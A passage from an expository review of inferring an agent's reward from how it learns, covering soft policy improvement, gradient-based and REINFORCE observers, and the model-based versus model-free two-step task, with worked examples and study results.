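Raising the payment for comedies until the agent switches would be simpler but unreliable, because a no-regret learner also responds to past payments. If it has done better so far than any fixed choice would have, it can ignore a new payment for some time without building up regret. Averaging over many rounds avoids this problem. The number of rounds needed grows with the inverse square of the error allowed and, in Zhang and colleagues' method, also with the cube of the number of actions. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) reduces the growth in the number of actions from cubic to linear. It also extends the approach to games with several stages in which the observer sees only the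 path that play took, assuming that the observer can label different situations and that the agent learns separately in each.

All these guarantees assume that a payment adds to the agent's reward without changing the rest of it. A person who enjoys a film less when paid to watch it would violate this assumption, and the observer would infer the wrong value for the film.

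## Inferring reward from successive improvements in behaviour

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an observer who assumes only that the agent has low regret may learn nothing beyond its best action. The agent reveals more if the observer also knows how each change in its behaviour depends on the reward. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) give the example of Alice, who learns a board game by playing against her grandfather while her friend Bob watches. Bob doesn't know the game or speak their language, but he can see which moves Alice gives up and which she makes more often, and may work out the aim of the game well enough to beat them both.

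### Soft policy improvement

Jacq and colleagues assume that the agent values some randomness as well as reward. At every step it gets its reward plus α times the entropy of its policy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. Entropy is 0 for an agent that always takes the same action and log 2, or 0.69, for one that tosses a coin between two. The "soft" Q-values of a policy π include this bonus for all later steps:

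Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

Suppose the agent has been following a policy π1 with soft Q-values Q1. A soft policy improvement replaces it with

π2(a | s) = exp(Q1(s, a) / α) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/α, except that the Q-values assume the agent will go on behaving as it did before, however badly that was.

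To infer the reward, the observer takes logarithms:

α log π2(a | s) = Q1(s, a) − α log Z(s).

The last term depends only on the state, and shaping a reward shifts Q-values in just this way. So α log π2 is the soft Q-value of π1 under R̄, a shaped version of the true reward. Putting it into the equation for soft Q-values gives

α log π2(a | s) = R̄(s, a) + γ · E[α log π2(a′ | s′) − α log π1(a′ | s′)].

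Here a′ comes from π1, so the average is −α times the KL divergence between the old and new policies at the next state. Rearranging gives

R̄(s, a) = α log π2(a | s) + αγ · E[KL(π1, π2) at s′].

A single improvement therefore determines the reward up to shaping if the observer knows both policies, the transition function, γ and α. A wrong α, like a wrong β, only rescales the inferred reward. If the reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, the observer can also remove the shaping and recover the reward up to a constant.

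Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between A, with a reward of 1, and B, with a reward of 0. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9. The agent first picks each action half the time. Its choice doesn't affect the future, so the Q-values differ by 1 and the improved policy picks A 88% of the time. Multiplying the logarithms of 0.88 and 0.12 by α gives −0.06 and −1.06. The KL divergence between the initial and improved policies is 0.43, and multiplying it by αγ adds 0.20 to both values. The inferred rewards are 0.13 and −0.87, which differ by 1, as the true rewards do.

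With only one state, the old policy affects only the constant, but it matters more when actions lead to different states. Suppose the walker is new to the area, and the park has a fork with a path by the pond and a muddy path. Compared with the street, the pond path is worth 1 more and the muddy path 3 less. Let α be 1, with no discounting. At first she tosses a coin at both the junction and the fork, so going into the park is worth −1 on average, or −0.31 with the entropy bonus. After one soft improvement, she takes the pond path 98% of the time once in the park, but she goes into the park on only 42% of evenings.

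| Choice | Log of new probability | KL divergence at next state | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street | −0.55 | 0 | −0.55 |
| Into the park | −0.86 | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| Pond path | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Muddy path | −4.02 | 0 | −4.02 |

An observer who assumed that the walker was Boltzmann-rational and had finished learning would infer that the park was worth 0.31 less than the street. The formula corrects for her having chosen at the junction before she had learned to avoid the mud. The pond route totals 0.45, exactly 1 more than the street, and the muddy route totals −3.55, exactly 3 less. The observer can now identify the pond route as the best way home, even though the walker has just moved away from it.

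### Observing behaviour instead of policies

Jacq and colleagues first tested the formula on a small gridworld with exact policies. A random policy scored −19.7, and one soft improvement raised the score to 0.72. The observer inferred a reward from these two policies, and the best policy for that reward scored 5.68, the maximum possible.

In practice the observer sees actions and has to estimate the policies. Jacq and colleagues' algorithm fits a policy to the behaviour after each update and applies the formula to each consecutive pair. It then looks for one reward function that fits all the results, allowing each pair its own shaping. They gave it 1,000 state-action pairs per update and a wrong α, 0.7 instead of 0.3, and tried it on agents that learned in four different ways:

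| How the agent learned | Updates observed | Agent's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps from a uniform to an optimal policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer outscored every agent except the Q-learner, which is good evidence that the agent need not follow the assumed rule exactly. The wrong α was an easy test, though, because it only changes the scale of the reward. The random steps also always contained some information about the goal, because they were mixtures of a uniform policy and an optimal one.

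Jacq and colleagues then used simulated robots that learned by PPO, a common policy-gradient method. On a scale where the first observed policy scores 0 and the last scores 1, an observer trained on the inferred reward reached 1.54 with a robot arm, 1.40 with a two-legged "cheetah" and 1.53 with a four-legged "ant". With a one-legged hopper it scored −0.99. The hopper often falls over early in training, and Jacq and colleagues suspect that the observer wrongly inferred that lying on the ground was rewarded.

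In these larger tasks, the algorithm started from a reward that imitated the agent's last observed behaviour, because otherwise it generalised badly to unfamiliar states. The researchers did not run ordinary IRL on the same data, and the IRL scores they quote for comparison come from near-optimal demonstrations, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier policies contributed.

### A gradient step as a linear equation

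Many agents don't jump to a new policy but adjust the old one slightly. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that the policy has numerical parameters θ, and that the agent moves them in the direction that increases its expected total reward J fastest:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η ∇J(θ(t)),

where η is the step size. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights w. If ψ(θ) lists the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy, then J is the weighted sum of those totals, and

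θ(t+1) − θ(t) = η ∇ψ(θ(t)) w.

The left-hand side is the observed change in the policy. The matrix ∇ψ describes how each feature total would change with each parameter, and the observer can estimate it from behaviour without knowing any rewards. Only the weights w are unknown, and the equation is linear in them. With several steps there are usually more equations than weights, so the observer chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors.

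In the original walk home, the features are minutes walked, with a weight of −1, and visits to the park, with a weight of 7. Let the walker take the park with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), starting from θ = 0, and let η be 0.4. The park route adds 5 minutes and one visit, so the gradient is p(1 − p) = 0.25 times (5 × −1 + 7), or 0.5, and θ rises by 0.2. The observer can work backwards to

5 w(minutes) + w(park) = 2,

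but can't separate the two weights. More steps at the same junction would only repeat this equation. Now suppose she sometimes walks home from another office, where the park adds only 2 minutes, and a separate parameter for that choice rises by 0.5. This gives

2 w(minutes) + w(park) = 5,

and the two equations together give weights of −1 and 7. At this point the walker still takes the street on 45% of evenings from the first office and 38% from the second.

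If the step size is constant but unknown, the observer recovers the weights up to a positive scale factor. An observer who assumed η = 0.8 would infer weights of −0.5 and 3.5 and still conclude that a visit to the park is worth 7 minutes. If the step size varies, Ramponi and colleagues alternate between solving for the weights and solving for the size of each step. They require every step size to be positive, which rules out the negated reward. Assuming that α is positive also rules it out for soft policy improvement.

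Inference is harder when the observer doesn't know the policy parameters. The observer then estimates them by behavioural cloning (fitting a policy to the recorded actions) and subtracts each estimate from the next to get the change. The errors in the two estimates can easily be larger than the change itself. With 100 choices at the junction before the update and 100 after it, the typical error in the change of θ is 0.28, while the true change is 0.2. With 10,000 choices each time, the error falls to 0.03. So the agent has to act many times between updates, or the observer has to see many updates. Ramponi and colleagues' error bound for known parameters has a part that shrinks only with more behaviour per update, not with more updates, although they saw no sign of this limit in their experiments.

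### Agents that did not follow gradients

Ramponi and colleagues compared their gradient-based method with Jacq and colleagues' method, which is based on soft policy improvement. They used estimated policy parameters and a gridworld with five kinds of square. The agents learned by Q-learning, soft policy improvement, soft value iteration or a policy-gradient method. The gradient-based method recovered the reward weights in all four cases, although only one of the agents followed gradients directly. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the policy-gradient agent and needed more updates for the agents using Q-learning and soft value iteration.

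They also tested both methods on the robot arm and the hopper, along with a third method, T-REX, which infers a reward from ranked behaviour. For T-REX, they assumed that later behaviour was better. They left out the first ten updates, which were too noisy. The gradient method found a useful reward in both tasks, although training with it was slower for the arm. The soft-improvement method failed again on the hopper, and T-REX failed on the arm. The comparison somewhat favours the gradient method, because the researchers gave it a few well-chosen features, while the other two methods had to learn a whole neural network. For the hopper, the features were the distance moved and the squared size of the action.

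A preliminary driving experiment broke the assumptions more severely. The driver followed adjustable rules, which don't have a gradient, and the observer approximated them with a linear policy. Ramponi and colleagues describe the inferred weights as quite similar to the real ones:

| Feature | Inferred weight | Real weight |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or breach of safety limits | 0.9424 | 0.9980 |
| Each time step | 0.0401 | 0.0017 |
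| Jerky movement | 0.0174 | 0.0003 |
| Driving very slowly | 0.0001 | 0.0000 |

The method found that crashes matter most, but it got the trade-offs badly wrong. One crash is as bad as nearly 600 time steps of delay under the real weights, but only about 24 under the inferred weights. A car that planned with the inferred reward would take far greater risks to save time.

### Seeing only states and actions

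Ramponi and colleagues' observer knows when each update happens, so it can fit one policy to the behaviour between two updates. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, consider an agent that changes too often for this. They assume that it learns by REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, with a known small learning rate η. In their version, after taking action a in state s at time t and arriving in s′, the agent changes its parameters by

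η γ^t R(s′) ∇ log π(a | s).

This makes the action more likely if the reward that follows is positive and less likely if it is negative. The observer doesn't need to choose features, because it trains a neural network to predict rewards that would account for the changes in the policy. The textbook version of REINFORCE uses the total reward from that step on instead of R(s′). An observer that applied Sivakumar and colleagues' rule to such an agent would credit early states with rewards that came later.

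The observer estimates the changing policy by grouping successive episodes into bundles and fitting one policy to each. Larger bundles contain more data but mix policies that differ more. Sivakumar and colleagues prove an error bound that reflects this trade-off, assuming that the policies in a bundle are independent. The bound is too loose to explain their experiment, which used bundles of 15 episodes and a discount rate of 0.999. It guarantees something there only if no action's probability changes by more than about 0.00002 per episode. That allows a change of at most 9 percentage points over all 5,000 episodes, which is too little for the agent to have learned its route.

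In the experiment, the agent crossed a 7-by-7 grid to a goal worth 20, over squares with penalties between 2 and 5. A new policy trained on the inferred reward scored 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The observer could already roughly infer the reward from only the first 750 episodes. Its estimates were least certain for squares the agent rarely visited.

The result depended on the size of the network used to imitate the agent. The agent's network had 16 hidden units. Imitating the agent with 8 or 24 units made no difference, but with 32 the score fell to 46.9. Different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour, so a change in the observer's parameters may not match the change in the agent's. Sivakumar and colleagues reduce this problem by using only the last layer of the network.

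### What each method sees and assumes

| | Jacq and colleagues | Ramponi and colleagues | Sivakumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed update | Soft policy improvement | Gradient step | REINFORCE step |
| Observer sees | Behaviour between known updates | Behaviour between known updates | Episodes in order |
| Observer knows | γ, and α for the scale | γ, the features and the form of the policy | γ, the learning rate and roughly the form of the policy |
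| Reward can be | Any function of state and action | A weighted sum of the features | Any function of the next state |

All three methods attribute every change in behaviour to the reward, so they infer the wrong reward when something else changes behaviour. Exploration causes no error if the assumed policy includes it. But suppose the agent choosing between A and B also picks at random a fifth of the time, and the assumed policy omits this. The agent then takes A 80% of the time instead of 88%, and the soft-improvement formula gives a reward difference of 0.71 instead of 1. If an agent tries an action more often out of curiosity, the gradient methods will infer that the action is rewarding.

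None of the three papers tests forgetting, which can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose the walker's θ has risen to 1, so she takes the park on 73% of evenings. The next gradient step would add 0.16 to θ. If she also forgets a fifth of what she has learned, θ falls by 0.04 overall. An observer who knows the step size but not about the forgetting infers that the park is worth 0.5 less than the street, when it is actually worth 2 more.

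Plateaus affect the methods differently. When the gradient is zero, a gradient agent stops changing and its behaviour provides no equation for the weights. The gradient can be close to zero even far from the best policy, since a walker who takes the park on 1% of evenings learns 25 times more slowly than one who takes it on half of them. Under soft policy improvement, an agent that has stopped changing must have reached its best policy, so the KL term vanishes and the formula treats the current behaviour as Boltzmann-rational. If the agent is merely stuck, the observer will infer a reward under which its mistaken behaviour is optimal.

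A soft improvement also never lowers the agent's combined reward and entropy. An observer who assumes every step is a soft improvement will explain a bad step with a reward that makes it look good, unless enough other steps contradict it. A gradient step can overshoot and make behaviour worse, but the linear equation still holds. The published version of Ramponi and colleagues' paper describes their method as "not affected" by such steps. The preprint's wording, "less affected", is more accurate because random errors in the agent's gradient tend to average out over many updates, but a systematic influence such as forgetting does not.

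### Seeing the parameters, or assuming no update rule

An observer who can directly read the agent's parameters avoids the errors of behavioural cloning. Krishnamurthy and Yin (2020), in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, consider many gradient agents that share a reward and start from random points. The observer reconstructs each gradient from two successive sets of parameters, then runs a noisy search using these gradients, giving more weight to those measured near the search's current position. In the long run, the search visits each setting of the parameters with a frequency proportional to the exponential of its expected reward, so the observer can recover the reward from the logarithm of these frequencies.

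This method requires no features, and the observer can use it to follow a reward that changes over time. If the observer doesn't know the agents' step size, it can't determine the scale of the reward. The method also gives only the expected total reward of each policy in that environment, so the observer would need a further step to find the reward of each action. *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics* (2023) adds guarantees that hold with a limited number of observations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) presents the approach alongside economists' tests of whether an agent is maximising anything.

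Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, infer reward without assuming an update rule. Their observer sees several imperfect agents, knows an upper limit on how much reward each one loses, and keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits. They prove that in some cases this set shrinks to the right answer while methods based on ranking the agents keep a fixed error.

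The observer could treat stages of one agent's learning as separate agents. Suppose the walker at first takes the street on half of all evenings and loses at most 1 per evening on average. The park is then at most 2 better or 2 worse than the street. Later she takes the street on 10% of evenings and loses at most 0.2 on average. The park could still be up to 2 better, but now at most 0.22 worse. This range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out that she is indifferent. The observer also needs a source other than her behaviour for the limits on her losses, and if one of these limits is too strict, the observer will discard her true reward.

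## Model-based and model-free choice in the two-step task

An observer who is wrong about how an agent learns may mistake the sign of its reward as well as the size, because the same choice can be evidence that one kind of agent wants something and that another kind dislikes it. The two-step task, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed for *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, makes this easy to see. They assumed that people wanted the money they were paid and used their choices to find out whether people plan or rely on stored values, which is the reverse of reward inference.

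### One reward, two updates

On each trial, a person chooses between two symbols, A and B, and arrives in one of two states, pink or blue. A leads to pink with probability 0.7 and to blue with probability 0.3, and B does the reverse. In either state, the person chooses between two new options and gets a coin or nothing. Each of the four options has its own chance of giving a coin, which drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so there is always something to learn. The transition probabilities stay the same.

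Both kinds of agent learn about the second choice in the same way. If Q2 is the value of the option chosen there, r is 1 for a coin and 0 for nothing, and α is the learning rate, then

Q2 ← Q2 + α (r − Q2).

They differ in how they value the first choice. A model-free agent stores a value for A and another for B. In the simplest version, it moves the value of its choice directly towards the reward:

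Q(A) ← Q(A) + α [r − Q(A)].

This update ignores which state A led to. A model-based agent works out both values afresh from the transition probabilities and the value V of each state, which is the value of the best option there:

Q(A) = 0.7 V(pink) + 0.3 V(blue)

Q(B) = 0.3 V(pink) + 0.7 V(blue)

Subtracting one from the other gives Q(A) − Q(B) = 0.4 [V(pink) − V(blue)]. A coin found in blue therefore makes B more attractive, even if A led there.

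Suppose an agent chooses A, lands in blue by a rare transition and finds a coin. For simplicity, let each state have only one option, every value start at 0.5, and α be 0.5. The value of blue rises to 0.75. The model-free agent also raises A to 0.75 and leaves B at 0.5, so it favours A. The model-based agent now values A at 0.575 and B at 0.675, so it favours B.

| After choosing A | Lead of A over B, model-free | Lead of A over B, model-based |
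|---|---|---|
| Common transition, coin | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Rare transition, coin | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Common transition, no coin | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| Rare transition, no coin | −0.25 | 0.10 |

Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, set out a more general model-free rule, SARSA(λ). It moves the value of the first choice twice, once towards the old value of the second option and once by a fraction λ of the surprise at the reward:

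Q(A) ← Q(A) + α [Q2 − Q(A)] + αλ (r − Q2).

With λ = 1, this is the simple rule above. With λ = 0, the coin raises only the value of the option in blue, and A's value doesn't rise until the next time A leads to blue. An observer who looked only at the next choice would see no response to the coin and might conclude the agent didn't care about it.

### Inferring the reward from a repeated choice

Suppose the observer knows the task but not whether the agent wants coins. The numbers here are invented. After reaching a coin by a rare transition, a planner switches its first choice 80% of the time if it wants the coin and repeats it 80% of the time if it dislikes the coin. A model-free agent does the reverse, repeating 80% of the time if it wants the coin and switching 80% of the time if it dislikes it. The observer starts with even odds, then sees the agent repeat its first choice.

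| Observer's assumption | Probability that the agent wants the coin, after a rare transition | The same, after a common transition |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based agent | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Model-free agent | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Either, with equal probability | 0.5 | 0.8 |

An observer who assumes the agent plans assigns a probability of 0.8 to its disliking the coin, while one who assumes it is model-free assigns 0.8 to its wanting the coin. If the observer considers both algorithms equally likely, the repeated choice is equally likely whether the agent wants or dislikes the coin, so the observer learns nothing about the reward. Observing more rare transitions makes it increasingly clear that the agent is either a planner that dislikes coins or a model-free agent that wants them, but the two remain equally likely. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's negated pair, the two explanations have opposite rewards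 but predict the same choices because their algorithms also differ.

Choices after common transitions are evidence of what the agent wants, because model-based and model-free agents both repeat a choice that led to something they want by a common transition. If the agent above also repeats its choice after reaching a coin by a common transition, the probability that it wants coins rises to 0.8. Its earlier choice, made after a rare transition, is then evidence about its algorithm, and the probability that it is model-free rises from 0.5 to 0.68. An observer with both kinds of trial can therefore learn the reward from the common transitions and the algorithm from the rare ones, if the agent is one of these two kinds and doesn't change.

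### Outcome devaluation

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes an older method psychologists used to tell planning from habit. An animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for pellets of another. The experimenters then make one flavour unappealing, for instance by pairing it with illness in a different place, and return the animal to the levers, which no longer deliver anything.

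A model-based animal predicts which pellet each lever would bring and prefers the lever for the flavour it still likes. A model-free animal relies on stored values for the levers, and nothing has happened at the levers to change those values, so it has no preference. The levers deliver no pellets during the test, because a model-free animal could otherwise learn the difference. The test uses two levers because an animal that had merely lost its appetite would press both less. Animals typically respond to devaluation early in training, but after long training under suitable conditions they may keep working for food they no longer want.

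A stored value is a weighted average of past rewards. With a learning rate of 0.1, the last ten rewards make up about 65% of it. Suppose a pellet was worth 1 during training and is worth −1 after the illness. While the levers deliver nothing, both stored values drift towards zero, and we can't infer the change from which lever the agent chooses. If the lever for that pellet still delivers it, the lever's stored value falls from 1 to 0.8, then 0.62, and drops below zero only after seven presses.

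Those presses show that the food was rewarding during training. An observer who treats them as evidence of current preferences will wrongly infer that the animal likes food that makes it ill. To infer a habitual agent's current reward, the observer has to know its history and learning rate or find other evidence, such as whether the animal eats the pellet when it gets one.

The test also works only because the experimenters know that the reward has changed. If the illness had not put the animal off the food, even a perfect planner would keep pressing, and the experimenters would wrongly conclude that it was acting from habit.

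### How people choose

Daw and colleagues gave 17 people 201 trials each, after telling them that each symbol led mainly to one of the states, but not which. People were more likely to repeat their first choice after a reward, as a model-free agent would be. The effect of the reward also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as it would for a model-based agent. The first pattern was clear in 14 people and the second in 10, including 7 who showed both.

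The researchers then fitted a hybrid model, in which each person chooses according to a weighted average of model-based and model-free values. The median weight on the model-based values was 39%, and the median λ was 0.57. The hybrid explained the choices better overall than either system alone, although they estimated that it best described only about half the population.

On these figures, a repeated choice after a rare transition would reveal little about a typical participant's reward. In the worked example, someone with the median weights and λ would have a lead for A of 0.13 after a common transition to a coin and 0.05 after a rare one. The two influences cancel at a model-based weight of 0.59. A quarter of the participants had a weight at least that high. If their other parameters were typical, repeating the choice would be no evidence that they wanted the coin, or would even be evidence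 that they didn't.

### Habits that resemble planning

Planning barely increases reward in the original task. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, a model-based agent tuned to maximise reward was rewarded on 55.7% of trials, and a model-free agent on 55.8%. Neither did significantly better than an agent that made its first choice at random and learned only about the second. An observer who assumed that the agent had low regret would therefore have no reason to favour one algorithm over another.

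Animals tend to give up on complicated strategies that bring little reward, so researchers who want to run the task with them have to make planning more worthwhile. Akam and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which common transitions occur 80% of the time and each second-step state has one option. One option is rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap at intervals. In this version, the planner got a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%.

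But this version made the usual analysis unreliable, because the model-free agent appeared to take the transitions into account. An agent that has already learned that A is better usually chooses A and will probably choose it again. Choosing the better option also makes rewarded common transitions and unrewarded rare transitions more frequent, so these outcomes tend to precede repeated choices even though the agent ignores transitions. Akam and colleagues removed the false signal by also accounting for whether the agent had chosen the better option. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) also showed that small changes to the design can make purely model-free agents produce the pattern usually attributed to planning.

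Akam and colleagues also found a second problem, which a better analysis doesn't solve. An agent could learn a fixed rule: choose A after a reward in pink or no reward in blue, and choose B after a reward in blue or no reward in pink. It can learn this rule by model-free trial and error, treating the last outcome as a cue. If A leads to blue by a rare transition and the agent is rewarded there, it then chooses B, as a planner would. In the simpler task, this agent earned more than the ordinary model-free agents.

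A more sophisticated agent estimates which state is currently better, updates that estimate after every outcome, and has a fixed habit for each case. It earned about as much as the planner and behaved very similarly in both versions of the task. The simple cue-follower is easier to detect because its choice depends only on the last trial, while a planner's depends on several earlier trials. When Akam and colleagues fitted all the candidate models to simulated choices, the model that had generated the data fitted best, but with real people the right model may not be among the candidates.

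An observer trying to infer the reward can safely mistake such a habit for planning as long as nothing changes, because both agents go where the coins are. But suppose A now leads mostly to blue, and the agent has just found a coin in blue. A planner that knows about the change chooses A. The cue-follower still chooses B and usually ends up in pink, so an observer who takes it for an informed planner will infer that it is avoiding coins. Such reversals can also be used to distinguish the two agents. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) describes a version of the task that occasionally swaps the transition probabilities, which makes fixed rules about the location of the last reward useless but still allows planning.

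### Confused planners

The evidence for model-free choice is open to a similar objection. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that people who got more detailed instructions made mostly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence. They write in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* that they were studying habits when they noticed that rewards sometimes had a negative effect that neither system could explain. Suspecting that people had misunderstood the task, they replaced the abstract symbols and probabilities with a story about causes and effects, and the signs of model-free learning disappeared.

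In simulations, they showed that the choices of a pure planner that misunderstands the task can look like a mixture of the two systems. They also found evidence that many participants do misunderstand it. If they are right, some of the 61% weight on model-free values in the original experiment may reflect confusion about the task. An observer would then need a model that corrects for false beliefs about the task, which is different from a model of stored values.

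Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023), in *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, repeated the experiment and confirmed that better instructions lead to more planning. But rewards still had a separate effect, which grew when it was easier to associate an option with a particular movement, such as always pressing the same key. We would expect this of a real habit, and misunderstanding doesn't obviously explain it. Ding's Caltech thesis adds evidence from brain scans of many participants, which showed both model-free and model-based learning signals in the striatum, an area involved in learning from reward.

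Recent results with the task vary. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025), a study of alcohol use disorder, found a mixture of model-based and model-free choice, with an average model-based weight of 0.63. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) used a variant in which only one of the four final options was likely to pay off at any time. It found little evidence of planning in any group, including healthy people. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) found that how much people plan depends on the demands of the environment. An observer therefore can't measure someone's model-based weight in one task and assume it applies in another.

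The observer also cannot isolate stored values by making people answer quickly. In earlier experiments, people chose between two fictional social groups, one leading to a shape that brought points and the other to a shape that lost them. The experimenters then swapped the shapes' outcomes. People could work out which group would now bring points, but a timed sorting test meant to capture their automatic reactions still favoured the group that had originally brought points, as if a stored value had failed to update. Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025), in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*, suggested that people had come to see that group as morally better, and that swapping the outcomes without showing the group gave them no reason to change their minds. In three experiments with 2,572 people, they found support for this explanation and showed that automatic reactions reflected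 planning once they removed this confound.

Treating a low model-based weight as a sign of strong habits is also risky. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* (2026) reviews three studies in which gamblers planned less than other people in the two-step task. It warns that such groups may also differ in motivation or in how well they understand the task, and leaves open whether gamblers have stronger habits. In several studies, however, people who failed to respond to devaluation also planned less in the two-step task, so the two tests give somewhat consistent results about planning.

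Kastner, Yokota and colleagues (2026) point out in *The choice-wide behavioral association study* that even the best-fitting of several models may describe behaviour badly. Their method instead searches all short sequences of choices for ones whose frequency differs between groups or correlates with a trait. In two-step data, it found a sequence that people with higher scores for compulsive behaviour used slightly more often (correlation 0.12). The method can reveal behaviour that neither standard model predicts, but the observer still needs some model to infer a reward from the sequence.

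### Which values are the person's preferences

An observer who could measure both sets of values perfectly would still have to decide what to do when they disagree. Melnikoff and Kurdi describe a driver who usually takes Exit 1 for the cheapest petrol, then learns that petrol is now cheaper at Exit 2. If she takes Exit 1 anyway, out of habit, few people would say that she prefers expensive petrol. Both systems have the same reward here, but the stored value is out of date. This suggests that the observer should use the model-based values.

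Plans can also be wrong. Barberis and Jin (2023), in *Model-free and Model-based Learning as Joint Drivers of Investor Behavior*, use the two systems to explain why investors don't act fully on their own forecasts. After a good year, investors expect much higher returns but raise their shareholdings only a little. Barberis and Jin propose that forecasts come from the model-based system, the only one that produces beliefs about the future, while shareholdings depend on both systems. An observer who assumed that these investors act on their stated beliefs might infer that they are very risk-averse. But Barberis and Jin also calculate that a less sophisticated investor's model-free system may perform better than the model-based one, because it is less affected by the investor's biased beliefs about the market. Giving priority to plans could then leave such an investor worse off by their own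 standards.

Butlin (2021), in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, considers the reward function, which underlies both systems, as a possible target for inference. He argues that if AI systems are to learn what people value, someone has to specify which of the many ways of valuing things they should learn, including choices, conscious desires, learned action values and reward functions. He defines a person's reward function as their innate disposition to treat things such as food, some social contact and injury as good or bad when learning. A taste for books or an attachment to a particular friend is learned, and would have been different in other circumstances, so the reward function is arguably more fundamental than either stored values or plans.

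Butlin tests this proposal by asking whether a life with high reward would be good for the person. Such a life would probably include food, relationships and little physical suffering. It might lack knowledge and achievement, unless learning is itself rewarding, as some psychologists think. But if reward is a signal inside the brain, direct brain stimulation could also produce a high-reward life, and many philosophers would deny that such a life is good. The forum post *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that an agent that plans ahead is generally trying to achieve something other than maximising its reward signal. An observer who inferred such an agent's aims from its plans would therefore be inferring something different from the reward signal, which is Butlin's target.

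De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, tries to reconcile the two systems by treating reward signals as evidence about a deeper quantity that the mind tries to estimate. Someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and then wants it less has corrected one piece of evidence with another. On this view, neither system should be trusted by default, and the observer should ask which is more accurate in each case.

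The walk home shows how the answer can change. When the gate was locked, the walker's stored value for the park was out of date and her plan to take the street was right. Now suppose the gate is open and she decides to take the street because it is five minutes shorter, forgetting how much she enjoys the park. Her plan values the park route at −15 and the street at −10. Her stored values, learned from actual evenings, are −8 and −10, so out of habit she walks through the park. In both cases she means to take the street and ends up on the park route, but in the second case her habit is the better guide to her reward.

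This comparison assumes a single reward that both systems can be right or wrong about. Butlin points out that the brain's learning systems may have different reward functions, in which case a person has no single reward function. Habit and planning could then continue to conflict even if both systems had perfect information and made no mistakes, and an observer who wanted one reward function would have to decide how much weight to give each system.

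## Q-learning and bandit agents

An observer who knows how an agent learns by trial and error can treat each change in its behaviour as a reaction to what has just happened. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) compared simulated agents that learn values from experience with stationary Boltzmann-rational agents. In several environments, the learners' behaviour revealed more about their rewards, but only to an observer who modelled the learning.

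### Three ways to update a stored value

The simulated learners keep the same policy throughout a trajectory, which is one run through the environment, and update it at the end. For each state and action in the trajectory, the agent calculates a target y from the rewards it received and moves its stored value towards that target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + [y − Q(s, a)] / (N + 1),

where N is the number of times it had already taken that action in that state. Each stored value is therefore the average of the targets so far. The agent puts these values into the Boltzmann formula to choose its actions. Giles and Chan used three kinds of target:

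- Q-learning uses y = r + γV(s′). This is the target from the first section, except that V is the average stored value under the agent's current policy, not the maximum.
- Direct evaluation adds up all the discounted rewards from that step to the end of the trajectory.
- TD(λ) mixes the two: y = r + γ[λy′ + (1 − λ)V(s′)], where y′ is the target for the next step. Setting λ to 0 gives Q-learning, and setting it to 1 gives direct evaluation.

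Suppose all stored values are zero, γ is 0.9, and the agent takes two steps, earning a reward of 10 only on the second. The target for the second step is 10 under every rule, but the target for the first step is 0 under Q-learning, 4.5 under TD(0.5) and 9 under direct evaluation. When the agent returns to the start, a direct evaluator strongly favours the same first step, while a Q-learner still values it no more than the alternatives. An observer could mistake this delay in learning for indifference to the reward, as with SARSA(λ) in the two-step task.

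### Replaying the agent's learning

The observer begins with a probability for each candidate reward function and sets up one simulated learner per candidate. All of them have the same starting values as the real agent, which Giles and Chan set to zero. For each trajectory, the observer then takes three steps:

1. Calculate how probable the agent's actions were under each simulated learner's current policy, and multiply the candidate's probability by that number.
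2. Work out which rewards the trajectory would have brought under each candidate.
3. Update each simulated learner with those rewards.

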